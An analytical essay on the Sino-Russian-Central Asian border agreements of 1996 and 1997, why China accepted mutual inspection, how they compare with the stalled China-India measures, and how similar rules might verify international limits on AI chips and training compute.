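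The war in Ukraine has had a similar effect. Russia sent large parts of its eastern armies to fight there from 2022, so it is unsurprising that its troops near China were below the limits in 2025. The war may also have made the inspections more informative, because the hosts have to explain any gap between a unit's listed and actual strength. Chinese inspectors visiting an understrength unit could learn about the state of the Russian army, though no public report mentions such a case.

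The other rival explanation is better relations, which give governments little reason to mass tanks against each other. Russia and China settled the last disputed parts of their border in 2004, and Xinhua lists joint exercises and regular joint patrols among the five countries' activities.

But the agreements may have contributed to those relations. Rashid Alimov, then secretary general of the SCO, told TASS (2016) that the 1996 agreement had produced practical steps to adjust troop numbers and had shown the five states' willingness to unite around a common idea of security. Alimov was hardly neutral, since the SCO traces its origin to that agreement, but the argument is reasonable. Regular data exchanges and visits could have made each side less afraid of the other, and so less inclined to add troops. If so, the agreements worked partly by improving relations, and an estimate of their effect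 cannot simply exclude the effect of better relations.

The most direct test is how close the governments' forces came to the ceilings, and the governments already have those figures. Russia's eastern forces would have been "below the limits" at either 95 or 40 per cent of a ceiling, but the ceiling probably held them back only if they stood near the higher figure for years.

Satellite pictures can be used to test whether the limits have affected where garrisons are built, without the governments' consent. The outer edge of the zone has no military importance apart from the agreements, so if garrisons built since 1999 cluster just beyond it, planners have been taking the limits into account. If construction shows no change at the line, other causes are more likely. Chinese bases that already stood outside the zone in 1997 would have to be excluded.

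China's border with India is a rougher comparison. The two countries also signed agreements on military restraint in the 1990s, but without an inspection system like this one, and their soldiers fought a deadly clash in 2020. This doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, because China and India also disagree about where their border runs, while Russia and China had settled theirs. A fair comparison would need a border with similar politics and no inspections.

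The strongest evidence of the agreements' effect would be a well-documented case in which a government wanted to send more troops but decided against it because of the agreements. One such case would be better evidence than another hundred favourable inspection reports. Staff papers could record a general proposing a new division inside the zone and a diplomat objecting, or the minutes of the Joint Control Group could record a side correcting an excess after a complaint.

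## Why China accepted mutual inspection here

China has not opened its internal papers on the border talks, so outsiders cannot read why its leaders decided to let foreign officers into Chinese barracks. Scholars, diplomats and journalists have instead worked backwards from the treaty terms and from China's situation in the 1990s. They have offered six reasons:

- a safer and cheaper frontier after the Soviet concessions;
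- equal ceilings between two roughly matched sides;
- a low military cost, because most Chinese troops stood further back;
- the secrecy of the arrangement and the exclusion of nuclear forces;
- help from Central Asian governments against Uyghur separatism;
- a wish to show an alternative to military alliances while NATO was preparing to expand.

Several of these may be true at once, but they do not fit the terms and the dates equally well.

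Wacker gave the most general explanation in 2001, concluding that Beijing joins binding multilateral arrangements only if the benefit clearly outweighs the loss of sovereignty, or if it loses no sovereignty at all. She drew on the American political scientist Miles Kahler, who argued that Asian governments avoid binding rules out of calculation, not because of their culture. He thought they were least willing to accept precise commitments when facing a much stronger government that tends to act alone, such as the United States. In the border talks, China and Russia were the strongest participants and could set the rules themselves.

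Wacker's rule is hard to disprove, because whenever Beijing signs an agreement, one can say afterwards that the benefits must have been large enough. The rule is useful only if one can identify the benefits and drawbacks independently of the decision to sign, which is partly possible for the border agreements.

### A safer and cheaper frontier

The Chinese political scientist Jia Qingguo, in *The Success of the Shanghai Five*, names four interests that the five governments shared: security, political stability at home, economic development and international prestige. China was moving from a planned economy to a market economy and from charismatic leaders to technocrats. Tension over Taiwan was rising, and Western governments were pressing China to accept their values. China therefore had a growing interest in keeping its north-western border quiet. Jia adds that the agreements let the five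 countries escape the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations alarm the other, and spend their limited resources at home.

The dates fit this explanation. Talks on border forces opened six months after Gorbachev announced in Beijing that he would cut Soviet forces. The presidents signed the 1996 Shanghai Agreement about a month after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. If China feared a conflict over Taiwan, it had good reason to want calm on its northern border.

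But China had already received much of the relief before it signed anything. According to Vorobyov, troop numbers on both sides fell on their own during the negotiations, and the word "reduction" in the title of the 1997 agreement is left over from the Soviet period. He goes too far in adding that the text does not deal with reductions, since one of its protocols sets out how to destroy tanks by cutting them up. Still, if the Soviet divisions had already gone, it is unclear why China would accept inspections to get rid of them.

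China probably accepted inspection because forces withdrawn from the border could come back. Chinese leaders had little confidence in their neighbour's politics. Wacker writes that they sympathised more or less openly with the plotters who tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. Internally, she writes, they judged the end of the Soviet Union a betrayal of socialism and mainly blamed Gorbachev and Yeltsin. Some doubted whether China should continue the rapprochement with Russia. A treaty with ceilings and inspections would bind whoever governed in Moscow next. China's objection in 1990 to counting withdrawn equipment as reduced supports this reading.

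China also wanted Russian arms. The United States and European countries had stopped selling it weapons after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Wacker calls Russia an irreplaceable partner in the modernisation of the Chinese army. Vorobyov remembers the Chinese as keen and even pushy buyers. Their first large contract, for Su-27 fighters, included training for Chinese pilots in Russia. Neither Wacker nor Vorobyov claims that Moscow made inspections a condition of these sales, and Moscow probably needed the money too much to insist on them. But a neighbour that supplies an army's best aircraft and trains its pilots already knows a good deal about that army, which makes an annual visit to a few regiments easier to accept.

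### The low military cost

In 1997 the Russian newspaper *Segodnya* complained that Russia bore most of the burden. Vorobyov, who is much friendlier to the agreements, also describes an uneven deployment but attributes it to terrain. He wrote in 2017 that the yearly data exchange and inspections confirmed that Chinese troops were still more spread out than Russian ones.

This explanation is the best documented of the six. In 1990 Soviet officials wanted data on whole military districts, which would have required China to list the main forces it kept against a Soviet attack. China instead got the data limited to the narrow strip, where it declared no tanks.

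Mutual inspection had little downside for China partly because its negotiators limited what inspectors could see before agreeing to inspections. The terrain allowed China to keep its main forces back from the border, but a zone 300 kilometres deep would still have covered many of them.

Mutual inspection also favoured China. In the east, Chinese officers gained access to regiments of one of the largest tank forces in Asia, while China had few heavy weapons to show in return. Russia benefited in turn from the high ceilings and the two sensitive areas.

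The fact that China had little to lose does not fully explain why it accepted inspection. In the west, China probably did have to reduce its forces, and the zone there includes garrison towns in Xinjiang. It therefore accepted some real exposure, although to the neighbours least able to use the information. China also had little to lose on its border with Mongolia, but did not set up a similar system of inspections there. It therefore needed some benefit to want an agreement, and the most plausible one is a check on the return of Russian forces.

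### Equal limits and unequal forces

The ceilings are the same for both sides, and the 1997 Moscow Agreement bars both from seeking unilateral military superiority, as Our China Story notes. The two sides' actual forces were not equal, however, so whether parity made inspection acceptable to China depends on whether parity means equal limits or equal forces.

| Relationship | Limits | Actual forces in the 1990s | Inspection |
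|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Joint Party, whole border zone | Equal | Roughly comparable in kind only if one adds up the four states | Yes |
| China and Russia, eastern section | Equal | Russia far stronger in heavy weapons inside the zone | Yes |
| China and the three Central Asian states, western section | Equal for the two sides as a whole | China far stronger than each of the three | Yes |
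| China and Russia, nuclear weapons | None | Russia far stronger | No |

China does not seem to have needed equal forces to accept inspection. It accepted inspection both in the eastern part of the zone, where it was weaker in tanks, helicopters and aircraft, and in the west, where it was much stronger. The three Central Asian states could not have matched China's forces even on their own territory. Wacker reports that Russian troops had patrolled Kyrgyzstan's border with China since 1992, and that the Kyrgyz defence minister did not announce until July 1999 that his country would take over the patrols.

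Parity may explain China's acceptance if forces beyond the border zone are counted. China had the larger army and Russia the better equipped one, and in the 1990s neither could have hoped to overrun the other, so they were roughly matched. On this view, China could show a Russian officer a half-empty strip because it had many divisions behind it. But this definition of parity is too loose to test, since it would fit most pairs of large countries that do not expect to conquer each other.

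China did obtain equal obligations throughout. This was possible because its four neighbours acted as a single side, the Joint Party. Kyrgyzstan could not plausibly have signed a treaty of equal ceilings with China on its own, but it could as part of a side that included Russia. The Joint Party also kept the burden of inspection even. After the reduction period, the western quota is two inspections a year for each side. If each of the four members had held its own quota of two, China would have had to admit eight teams a year in the west, and each neighbour only two. The two-sided form therefore benefited China, but no source shows that China asked for it for this reason. The four states had created their joint delegation for the talks on the border line, mainly for their own benefit.

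Chinese writing on other countries offers another clue to how Chinese specialists think about parity. *冷战时期美苏建立信任措施实践述评* ("A review of American and Soviet practice in confidence-building during the Cold War"), a study that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in translation, lists four reasons why Washington and Moscow began to agree on such measures. The first is the changing balance of power, as the United States was stuck in Vietnam, its economic lead was narrowing, and it had lost its nuclear monopoly. In this account, the stronger side starts to bargain when its lead begins to shrink. That matches the Soviet Union of the late 1980s, which negotiated seriously on border forces once it could no longer afford them. This explanation depends on how the balance is changing, though, and does not require the two sides to be equal.

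### A strip of land among neighbours

The agreements apply to five countries and to land within 100 kilometres of a border. Wacker's evidence suggests that this regional focus mattered a good deal to Beijing. When Kazakhstan proposed an Asia-wide conference on confidence-building and Russia proposed a security system for north-east Asia, China approved in words but was passive or negative in practice. Wacker expected China to have no interest in enlarging the group, because that would blur its regional focus. A similar arrangement in north-east Asia would have had to include Japan and American forces, so China could not have set the rules with one friendly partner.

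However, a regional agreement cannot be a general requirement for China to accept inspection. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, the same month it signed the second border agreement in Moscow. The convention is worldwide, includes the United States and allows international inspectors to visit Chinese chemical plants and former weapons facilities. It bans chemical weapons for every party, so none is allowed a larger arsenal than another, and China's defence did not depend on them. Like the border agreements, it therefore imposed equal obligations and required little military sacrifice from China, even though it was not regional.

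### Secrecy and the forces left out

Several features of the arrangement would have reassured a secretive government, though nobody has argued that secrecy alone persuaded China. Wacker notes that the negotiators worked behind closed doors and that little was known even about the subjects of their talks. Each side gives its data only to the other, and the data are limited. Each army tells the other how many tanks a regiment has and where it is based, but has no general duty to explain what its staff is planning. Vladimir Rushailo, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in 2001 that the confidence-building measures between Russia and China did not provide for an exchange of operational information. By Wacker's account, this was an obstacle to a planned joint database on terrorism.

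The record does not show that China insisted on keeping the data confidential, and no available draft shows which side proposed that duty. Russia, not China, obtained closed districts inside the zone. China was also willing to publish the rules, and the five governments sent the text of the 1996 Shanghai Agreement to the United Nations 17 days after signing it, in the letter from Qin and colleagues. Confidentiality would have suited Russia, which had bases facing Japan, at least as well as China.

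The exclusion of nuclear forces is easier to assess, because China and Russia made a nuclear agreement in the same period. Their September 1994 promises on first use and targeting included no inspections. A crew can retarget a missile within minutes, and an outsider cannot see where it is aimed. Within three years, China made Russia a verified commitment on tanks and an unverified one on missiles, so its general attitude toward Russia cannot explain the difference.

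It is less certain why the agreements left out nuclear forces, since these differed from conventional forces in several ways at once. Russia had many thousands of nuclear warheads and China a few hundred. China's missiles, unlike its infantry regiments, depended on concealment to survive a first strike. Most nuclear weapons also had nothing to do with the border strip. Russia did not want to open its own missile bases to China either, so the omission does not reflect Chinese reluctance alone.

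### Help against Uyghur separatism

More than seven million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, lived in Xinjiang in 1990. Wacker counts over 275,000 more in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where some had organised to campaign for an independent East Turkestan. She and Jia both link China's friendliness towards Central Asia to its fear of unrest in Xinjiang. Wacker writes that Beijing courted the new republics from the start partly to stop what she calls the "independence virus" from spreading to Xinjiang.

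Before the Shanghai summit, Uyghur groups protested in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and appealed to both governments not to sign, because they expected the agreement to end any hope of official support for their cause. Wacker thinks they had no realistic hope of such support. The region's ruling elites all wanted stability and intact borders, and from December 1991 China had pressed each government not to tolerate anti-Chinese activity on its territory. Some governments temporarily banned Uyghur organisations, arrested their members and in some cases extradited them.

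This evidence shows that China had the motive but does not connect it with inspections. China obtained the bans and extraditions through ordinary bilateral pressure, so it did not need to accept Kazakh inspections in Xinjiang in return. The treaty terms do not show a connection either. The 1996 agreement provides for border troops to cooperate against unlawful activities in general. Excluding border troops, more than nine-tenths of the personnel allowed under the 1997 ceilings are in the eastern section, far from any Uyghur area.

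The chronology counts against the idea that China accepted inspection to gain Central Asian help against separatism. China and the Soviet Union agreed on the principles of the military talks in April 1990, when there were no independent Central Asian states to ask for help. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Summit meetings among China, Russia, Kazakstan, Kirghistan and Tajikistan* covers military trust and good-neighbourly relations in its passages on the 1996 and 1997 summits. It first mentions separatism in its passage on 1998, when Jiang Zemin urged the five countries to oppose it firmly. Jia writes in a later paper, *The Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, that even in 2001 China expected little progress from joint efforts against terrorism, separatism and extremism. In his view, the members signed their agreement on these threats mainly to show political support for one another.

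Separatism can therefore help explain why China continued the western part of the talks after 1991, and why the group of five continued after its original task was complete. It explains very little about the force ceilings or verification.

### NATO, Japan and the "new security concept"

The presidents met in Shanghai nine days after the United States and Japan renewed their security alliance, and in Moscow a few months before NATO invited its first new members from the former Eastern bloc. Wacker finds it plausible that both developments sped up the two agreements. According to Wacker, *Wen Wei Po*, a Hong Kong newspaper close to Beijing, at the time contrasted the Shanghai document, which it said would protect peace and reduce military activity, with the growth of NATO and the American alliance with Japan, which it attributed to hegemonism and power politics.

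Jia also cites reputation. China's image was still suffering from the events of 1989, and as its economy grew, more foreigners began to see it as a threat. The Shanghai Five offered China a way to appear benign and responsible. Russian officials promoted the 1996 agreement too. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Versus the Far East on Russo-Chinese Border*, Alexander Panov, a deputy foreign minister, called it a de facto non-aggression pact and the basis for a security mechanism in the Asia-Pacific region.

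China's leaders later presented such cooperation as a "new security concept", meaning security through dialogue, equality and mutual trust, without alliances or a common enemy. Jia's later paper describes the "Shanghai Spirit" of 2001 in these terms, but adds a sceptical "allegedly". He also doubts that China was following a grand design. He thinks it worked out its approach as it went, and expected more of the group as events unfolded. The concept seems to have given a name and a wider purpose to agreements that China had begun to negotiate for other reasons.

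China's wish for a good image explains the summits better than the inspections. A government can impress foreign opinion with a ceremony, a text and some generous numbers, without accepting inspections. The parties did not publish the 1997 agreement when they signed it, and the inspection reports are still secret, so outsiders could not see the most demanding part of the bargain. If China had mainly wanted to promote a model, it would probably also have pressed other neighbours to adopt the whole system. Its coolness towards the Kazakh and Russian proposals suggests that it did not.

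The negotiators had aimed for an agreement in 1994, so it was already late. NATO's plans and the alliance with Japan may have brought it about sooner than expected in spring 1996, when Russia's defence minister still thought a deal on troops unlikely, but they did not determine its contents.

### The agreement with India

On 29 November 1996, between the Shanghai and Moscow signings, the Chinese and Indian foreign ministers signed a military agreement in New Delhi. It applies along the line of actual control, which separates the territory each army holds in the Himalayas. China and India fought a war there in 1962 and have never agreed on the border. *Fact-Sheet on Agreements Signed* (1997), an Indian summary in the *Journal of Peace Studies*, shows that the agreement had much in common with the Shanghai and Moscow agreements but left much to be settled later.

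| Subject | Agreements of 1996 and 1997 with the Joint Party | Agreement of 1996 with India |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Forces in the border area may not attack the other side | Neither side may use its military capability against the other |
| Zone | 100 kilometres deep, drawn on maps | Left to later talks |
| Ceilings | Fixed in numbers for people and six categories of weapons | Promised for people and at least six categories of weapons; numbers left to later talks |
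| Large exercises | Ban above 40,000 people in the east and 4,000 in the west | To be avoided above about 15,000 people near the line |
| Notice of exercises | Compulsory above 25,000 people | Compulsory above about 5,000 people |
| Combat aircraft | No minimum distance from the border | None within 10 kilometres of the line without notice |
| Doubts | Questions, then inspections | Questions |

China's agreement with India requires notice of much smaller exercises than the earlier Shanghai agreement does, and only the Indian agreement keeps combat aircraft away from the line. Its limit on the size of exercises falls between the limits for the eastern and western parts of China's northern border. It also bans shooting, blasting and hunting within two kilometres of the line, with some exceptions, and requires patrols that meet face to face to show restraint and consult immediately.

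China and India had planned to go further. In September 1993 they agreed to reduce their forces along the Line of Actual Control and to consult on the form, method and scale of "effective verification measures". Their 1996 agreement added an exchange of data on forces and weapons. *Key Developments in the Sino–Indian CBM Process* (Devabhaktuni, Rudolph and Sevak 1998), in a handbook for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, sets out both commitments.

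China and India have not carried out the central parts of their agreement. They have not agreed on the zones or the ceilings and have never set up inspections, and there is no public sign of a regular data exchange. The main reason is in Article X of the agreement, which makes full implementation of some provisions depend on a common understanding of where the line of actual control runs. The article promises an exchange of maps to reach that understanding, but the governments exchanged maps only for the short and least disputed middle sector. Joshi, an Indian analyst, also notes that views of the line differed and that the reduction of forces had to wait for consultations.

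Talks on the border itself did not fill the gap. The Hindu describes a three-step plan for which India and China appointed special representatives in 2003. They finished the first step, a set of political principles, in 2005. They began negotiating the second, a framework for a settlement, but never completed it. Meanwhile, the measures meant to keep the peace came under growing strain.

China and Tajikistan had not settled their border when they signed, but each government knew where its own guards stood and where the other's began, even if it claimed more. Vorobyov writes that no treaty had ever fixed the border in the Pamirs, where a provisional line of contact separated the two states. In parts of the Himalayas, by contrast, Chinese and Indian patrols visited the same valleys, so the two armies disagreed about which ground each controlled. Without agreement on that, nobody can measure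 a zone or say which camps lie inside it.

Legal wording could not solve this problem. The Indian agreement, like the 1997 Moscow Agreement, states that its measures do not affect either side's claims. Such a clause was enough to let negotiators in the north draw a line for military purposes, but China and India could not agree even on a line that left their claims open, presumably because each army feared that a map would become the starting point for the final settlement despite the clause.

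Terrain was a second difficulty. The future ceilings were to take account of terrain, roads and the time needed to move troops in or out. China's troops in Tibet are on a high plateau with comparatively easy roads to the line, while Indian troops have to climb to it through steep valleys. If both withdrew the same distance, China could return faster. Russia accepted a similar disadvantage in 1997 in exchange for ceilings high enough to keep most of its army in place. China and India never got as far as negotiating numbers, so they could not strike a similar bargain.

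Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh on 15 June 2020. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. *India-China Border Agreements* (Kumar, 2020) describes the clash as the most serious in casualties since 1967, and notes the oddity of soldiers from two nuclear powers killing one another without firearms. The ban on shooting near the line had evidently shaped their behaviour, but the rule on restraint between patrols had failed, and they fought with clubs and stones.

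The crisis also showed why the lack of agreed troop ceilings was a problem. Both armies sent tens of thousands of soldiers to the region without breaking any agreed limit. The two governments have since restored some patrols, but according to a commentary in Asia Times, there is still no enforceable way to verify that troops have withdrawn.

Inspections would not necessarily have prevented the deaths. A team that announces its visit ten days ahead and counts tanks in a barracks would not have stopped two patrols from meeting in a valley. Ceilings and inspections might have slowed the build-up before and after the clash, but the fight itself happened because the line was uncertain. The northern agreements offer no remedy for that, since the countries that signed them had already settled most of their border.

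The Indian case is a valuable test of the explanations because so much was the same, yet it didn't produce a working system. The Chinese president and the year were the same, and China had the same interest in looking peaceful. It also had a reason to want India's help against separatism, since the Dalai Lama and the Tibetan exile government were based there. Jia considers shared norms, such as respect for sovereignty and non-interference, one secret of the Shanghai Five's success. These norms were if anything older between China and India, which had written them into an agreement on Tibet in 1954, and Devabhaktuni and colleagues note that the 1993 agreement begins by repeating them. Jia also praises the Shanghai Five's gradual approach, which China and India followed too, with modest measures in 1993 and more ambitious ones in 1996.

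The two cases differ in other ways. In the north, the border was mostly agreed, the stronger side had already made large withdrawals, and the parties put numbers into the text. But the comparison cannot show that China would have refused to admit Indian inspectors, because the talks stopped before Beijing had to decide, and India might have been the one to refuse.

### The argument against nuclear transparency

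China says it refuses openness about its nuclear forces because openness helps the strong. Beijing Review (2012), an official weekly, argued that a powerful country deters others by showing what it has, while a weaker one becomes more vulnerable when it exposes its limited means. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in 2020 that "hostile policies" of the United States forced China to keep some ambiguity, and that it would join arms talks only if Washington reduced its arsenal to a level similar to China's, as Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. China's 2025 arms control white paper still calls on the states with the largest arsenals to make deep and verifiable cuts first, according to The Tribune's *China reaffirms its opaque nuclear posture*, and insists that nuclear transparency must be voluntary and suit national conditions, according to the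 Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*. By the same reasoning, China should have refused to let Russian inspectors into the north-east, where it had far fewer heavy weapons in the zone than Russia. It accepted them, which suggests that being weaker is not its whole objection. Knowing where a regiment is based helps an enemy little, because the regiment can move and others stand behind it, but an enemy that knows where a small nuclear force is hidden might destroy most of it in one attack. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, whose work the Union of Concerned Scientists summarises, has suggested that China may become readier to discuss measures that reduce nuclear risk as it grows more confident that its weapons would survive an attack.

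### Which conditions the evidence supports best

The table ranks the conditions by how well the treaty terms, the dates and the comparisons support them. The ranking is a judgement, and the conditions in the middle have similar support.

| Rank | Condition | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspection did not expose the forces on which China's security depended | China sought a narrow zone, listed no tanks in it and kept nuclear weapons out; chemical weapons fit too | Explains why China could agree, not why it wanted to |
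| 2 | Both sides knew where the line ran | The Indian agreement makes progress depend on it; a known line of contact was enough in the Pamirs | Specific to agreements about territory |
| 3 | The stronger side had already pulled back, and China wanted to keep it back | Talks followed the cuts of 1989; China resisted counting withdrawals as reductions | Most of the relief came without inspections |
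| 4 | Obligations were equal | Ceilings and quotas are the same for both sides | No evidence that China would have refused unequal terms in its favour |
| 5 | Outsiders, above all the United States, had no part in the rules and no access to the data | China was cool towards wider schemes | It accepted worldwide inspections on chemical weapons |
| 6 | China wanted to show an alternative to alliances | Timing of the two summits; Chinese press comment | Inspections were secret; the same motive existed with India |
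| 7 | China wanted help against separatism | Uyghur protests; pressure on Central Asian governments | The talks began earlier, and China got the help by other means |

Equality of actual forces is not on the list because China accepted inspection both where it was weaker and where it was stronger. People who cite the border agreements as proof that China needs parity are usually thinking of the equal ceilings, which fall under the fourth condition.

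The first condition ranks above the second because it applies to tanks, missiles and chemical weapons alike, while knowledge of the line could matter only on a border. The third would rank higher if a Chinese document confirmed that fear of a Russian return persuaded Beijing. The current evidence for this is a negotiating position from 1990 and the general mood in Beijing after 1991.

These cases are too few to prove that any of the conditions was necessary. There are only four, fewer than the number of conditions: a working system of border inspections, a stalled agreement with India, a refusal on nuclear weapons and a worldwide treaty on chemical weapons. Several conditions were also present or absent together. On the northern border, the Soviet withdrawal, the settlement of the boundary and the warmer relations all followed from the same political change, so the record cannot show what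 would have happened without one of them. A condition could also have made agreement easier without being required for it. A single additional case can weaken the argument that a plausible condition was necessary, as the chemical weapons treaty did for the regional condition.

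## How the border rules would translate to chips and data centres

Under the border agreements, governments count tanks and soldiers. Any agreement that limits AI development also needs something to count, and most proposals choose compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Developers of the strongest models also need thousands of chips, which very few factories can make.

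*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published counterpart to the border agreements. It sets out, article by article, a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so they set very low limits. Most of the treaty's mechanisms would also work with higher limits. They measure chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

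| Job | Border agreements | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 3,900 tanks per side, among other limits | No training run above 10²⁴ operations |
| Declared sites | Units and stores with limited weapons | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| New data | Every year | Every 90 days |
| Notice of activity | 10 days before an exercise of more than 25,000 people | Report and approval before a run of more than 10²² operations |
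| Notice of movement | 10 days before 9,000 troops or 250 tanks enter the zone | 14 days before any transfer of AI chips, plus approval |
| Answer to a doubt | Within seven days | Within five days |
| Inspection of a suspect place | Ten days' notice, within a quota of two a year per section | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country |
| Sensitive places | Closed to inspectors | Less physical access, more automated checks |

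### A ceiling on chips or on training

The 1997 ceilings limit what each side has. An AI agreement could do the same by capping the number of chips, or it could cap the number of operations that go into training one model. The two are related by a simple formula:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of top speed that chips reach in practice. If a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

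Researchers disagree widely on how high a cap should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them limit training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The example run would exceed the two lower limits but not the two higher ones. A cap on processing speed is the nearest equivalent to a ceiling on tanks. The two proposals with the highest training limits also set such caps, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed.

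Some laws already set thresholds for computing operations, though only to trigger safety duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

A cap on chips is easier to check than a cap on training, but it also restricts harmless work, such as running existing models for customers. A cap on training restricts only the activity that worries governments, but inspectors then have to find out how the chips have been used, since the same chips can run an existing model one day and train a new one the next. The border agreements did not raise this problem, because inspectors could count tanks without knowing how they had been used.

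### Declared data centres and chip registers

Under the draft, each country has 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. An owner may keep up to 16 H100s elsewhere. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on one task. The draft also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any declared group from an international airport within 12 hours, the usual limit for escorts on the Chinese border.

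The draft register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to one another. On the border, inspectors used serial numbers mainly to follow a weapon through its destruction. For chips, the numbers would matter from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new chip because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines.

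Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI matched just 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

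Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. These would check whether exported chips stay where they are allowed to be, whether the buyer is legitimate and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later help to monitor an international agreement.

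Once chips are at declared sites, counting them requires little new technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods proposes site visits like those under START, the American-Soviet nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

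Inspecting chips and data centres would require many more visits than inspecting the Chinese border, where the two sides make eight inspections a year in total. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre that compared compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection regimes.

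The draft handles suspect sites faster than the 1997 Moscow Agreement, but it would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. Inspecting such a site needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. The 1997 agreement has no such step. The drafters could close this serious gap by denying the inspected country a vote.

### Notice of training runs

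Under the border agreements, a government announces a large exercise but doesn't need its neighbour's consent to hold it. The draft treaty requires approval for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Before such a run, the developer's government must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can pause it later if the model shows worrying abilities.

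The draft's reporting threshold is also more useful than the one in the border agreements. In the western part of the border zone, no lawful exercise is large enough to require notice. The draft requires a report at 1 per cent of the cap, so the other side gets information long before anyone approaches the limit.

Notice only works if the other side has some chance of spotting a false or missing one. Satellites can see 25,000 soldiers in the field, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or running one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a check that works from the inside:

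1. The developer declares what the chips did and keeps records of intermediate results.
2. The inspecting side picks random segments and repeats them on its own secured chips.
3. It compares the results with the developer's records.
4. It uses measurements such as power consumption to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total, and looks for any that the declaration leaves out.

A dishonest developer might fake records that pass the third step without doing the declared work, so inspectors would need further tests. The fourth step is imprecise because power consumption only roughly indicates how many operations a chip performed.

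### Secret data and sensitive sites

The border agreements protect secrets only with a promise not to pass the data on. This is tolerable for the position of a regiment, because a neighbour cannot copy a regiment by knowing where it is. But an AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A promise of secrecy would therefore be a poor safeguard for weights worth billions of dollars.

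Harack and colleagues propose a way for a government to prove facts about a model without handing the model over. As the developer's computers work, they produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings derived from the code, data and weights. The strings do not reveal this material, but if it were changed afterwards, it would no longer match them. The developer later loads the material into a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. Computers there check it against the strings and run the other government's tests on it. Only the results leave the building, such as whether the run stayed below the cap.

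The commitments have to cover everything the chips did, or a developer could leave out the forbidden run. Harack and colleagues see two ways to ensure this. One relies on confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips that lets several parties use data without seeing it. The other places recording devices in the network outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second approach but does not address how to find undeclared chips.

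If these methods worked, they would protect secrets better than anything in the 1997 agreement. Governments would still have to disclose where their data centres are. Baker and colleagues think these locations are less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

Military and intelligence data centres are a harder case. Russia kept inspectors out of Khabarovsk and Vladivostok entirely. Scher and colleagues would instead admit fewer foreign inspectors to sensitive data centres and rely more on automated monitoring, while still requiring proof that the chips do no forbidden work. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments build AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections would expose less of it. Moving the Pacific Fleet out of Vladivostok to allow inspections would have been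 impractical for Russia, but owners can still choose the sites of the many data centres that have not been built.

### What hidden or exempt chips could do

Suppose a country hides 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, or that it has 20,000 chips at a military site where inspectors are not allowed to check what they do. At the same speed and utilisation, the formula gives the results below.

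| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year | Time to reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 90 days |
| 20,000 at an exempt site | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 450 days |
| 5,000 hidden | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,800 days |

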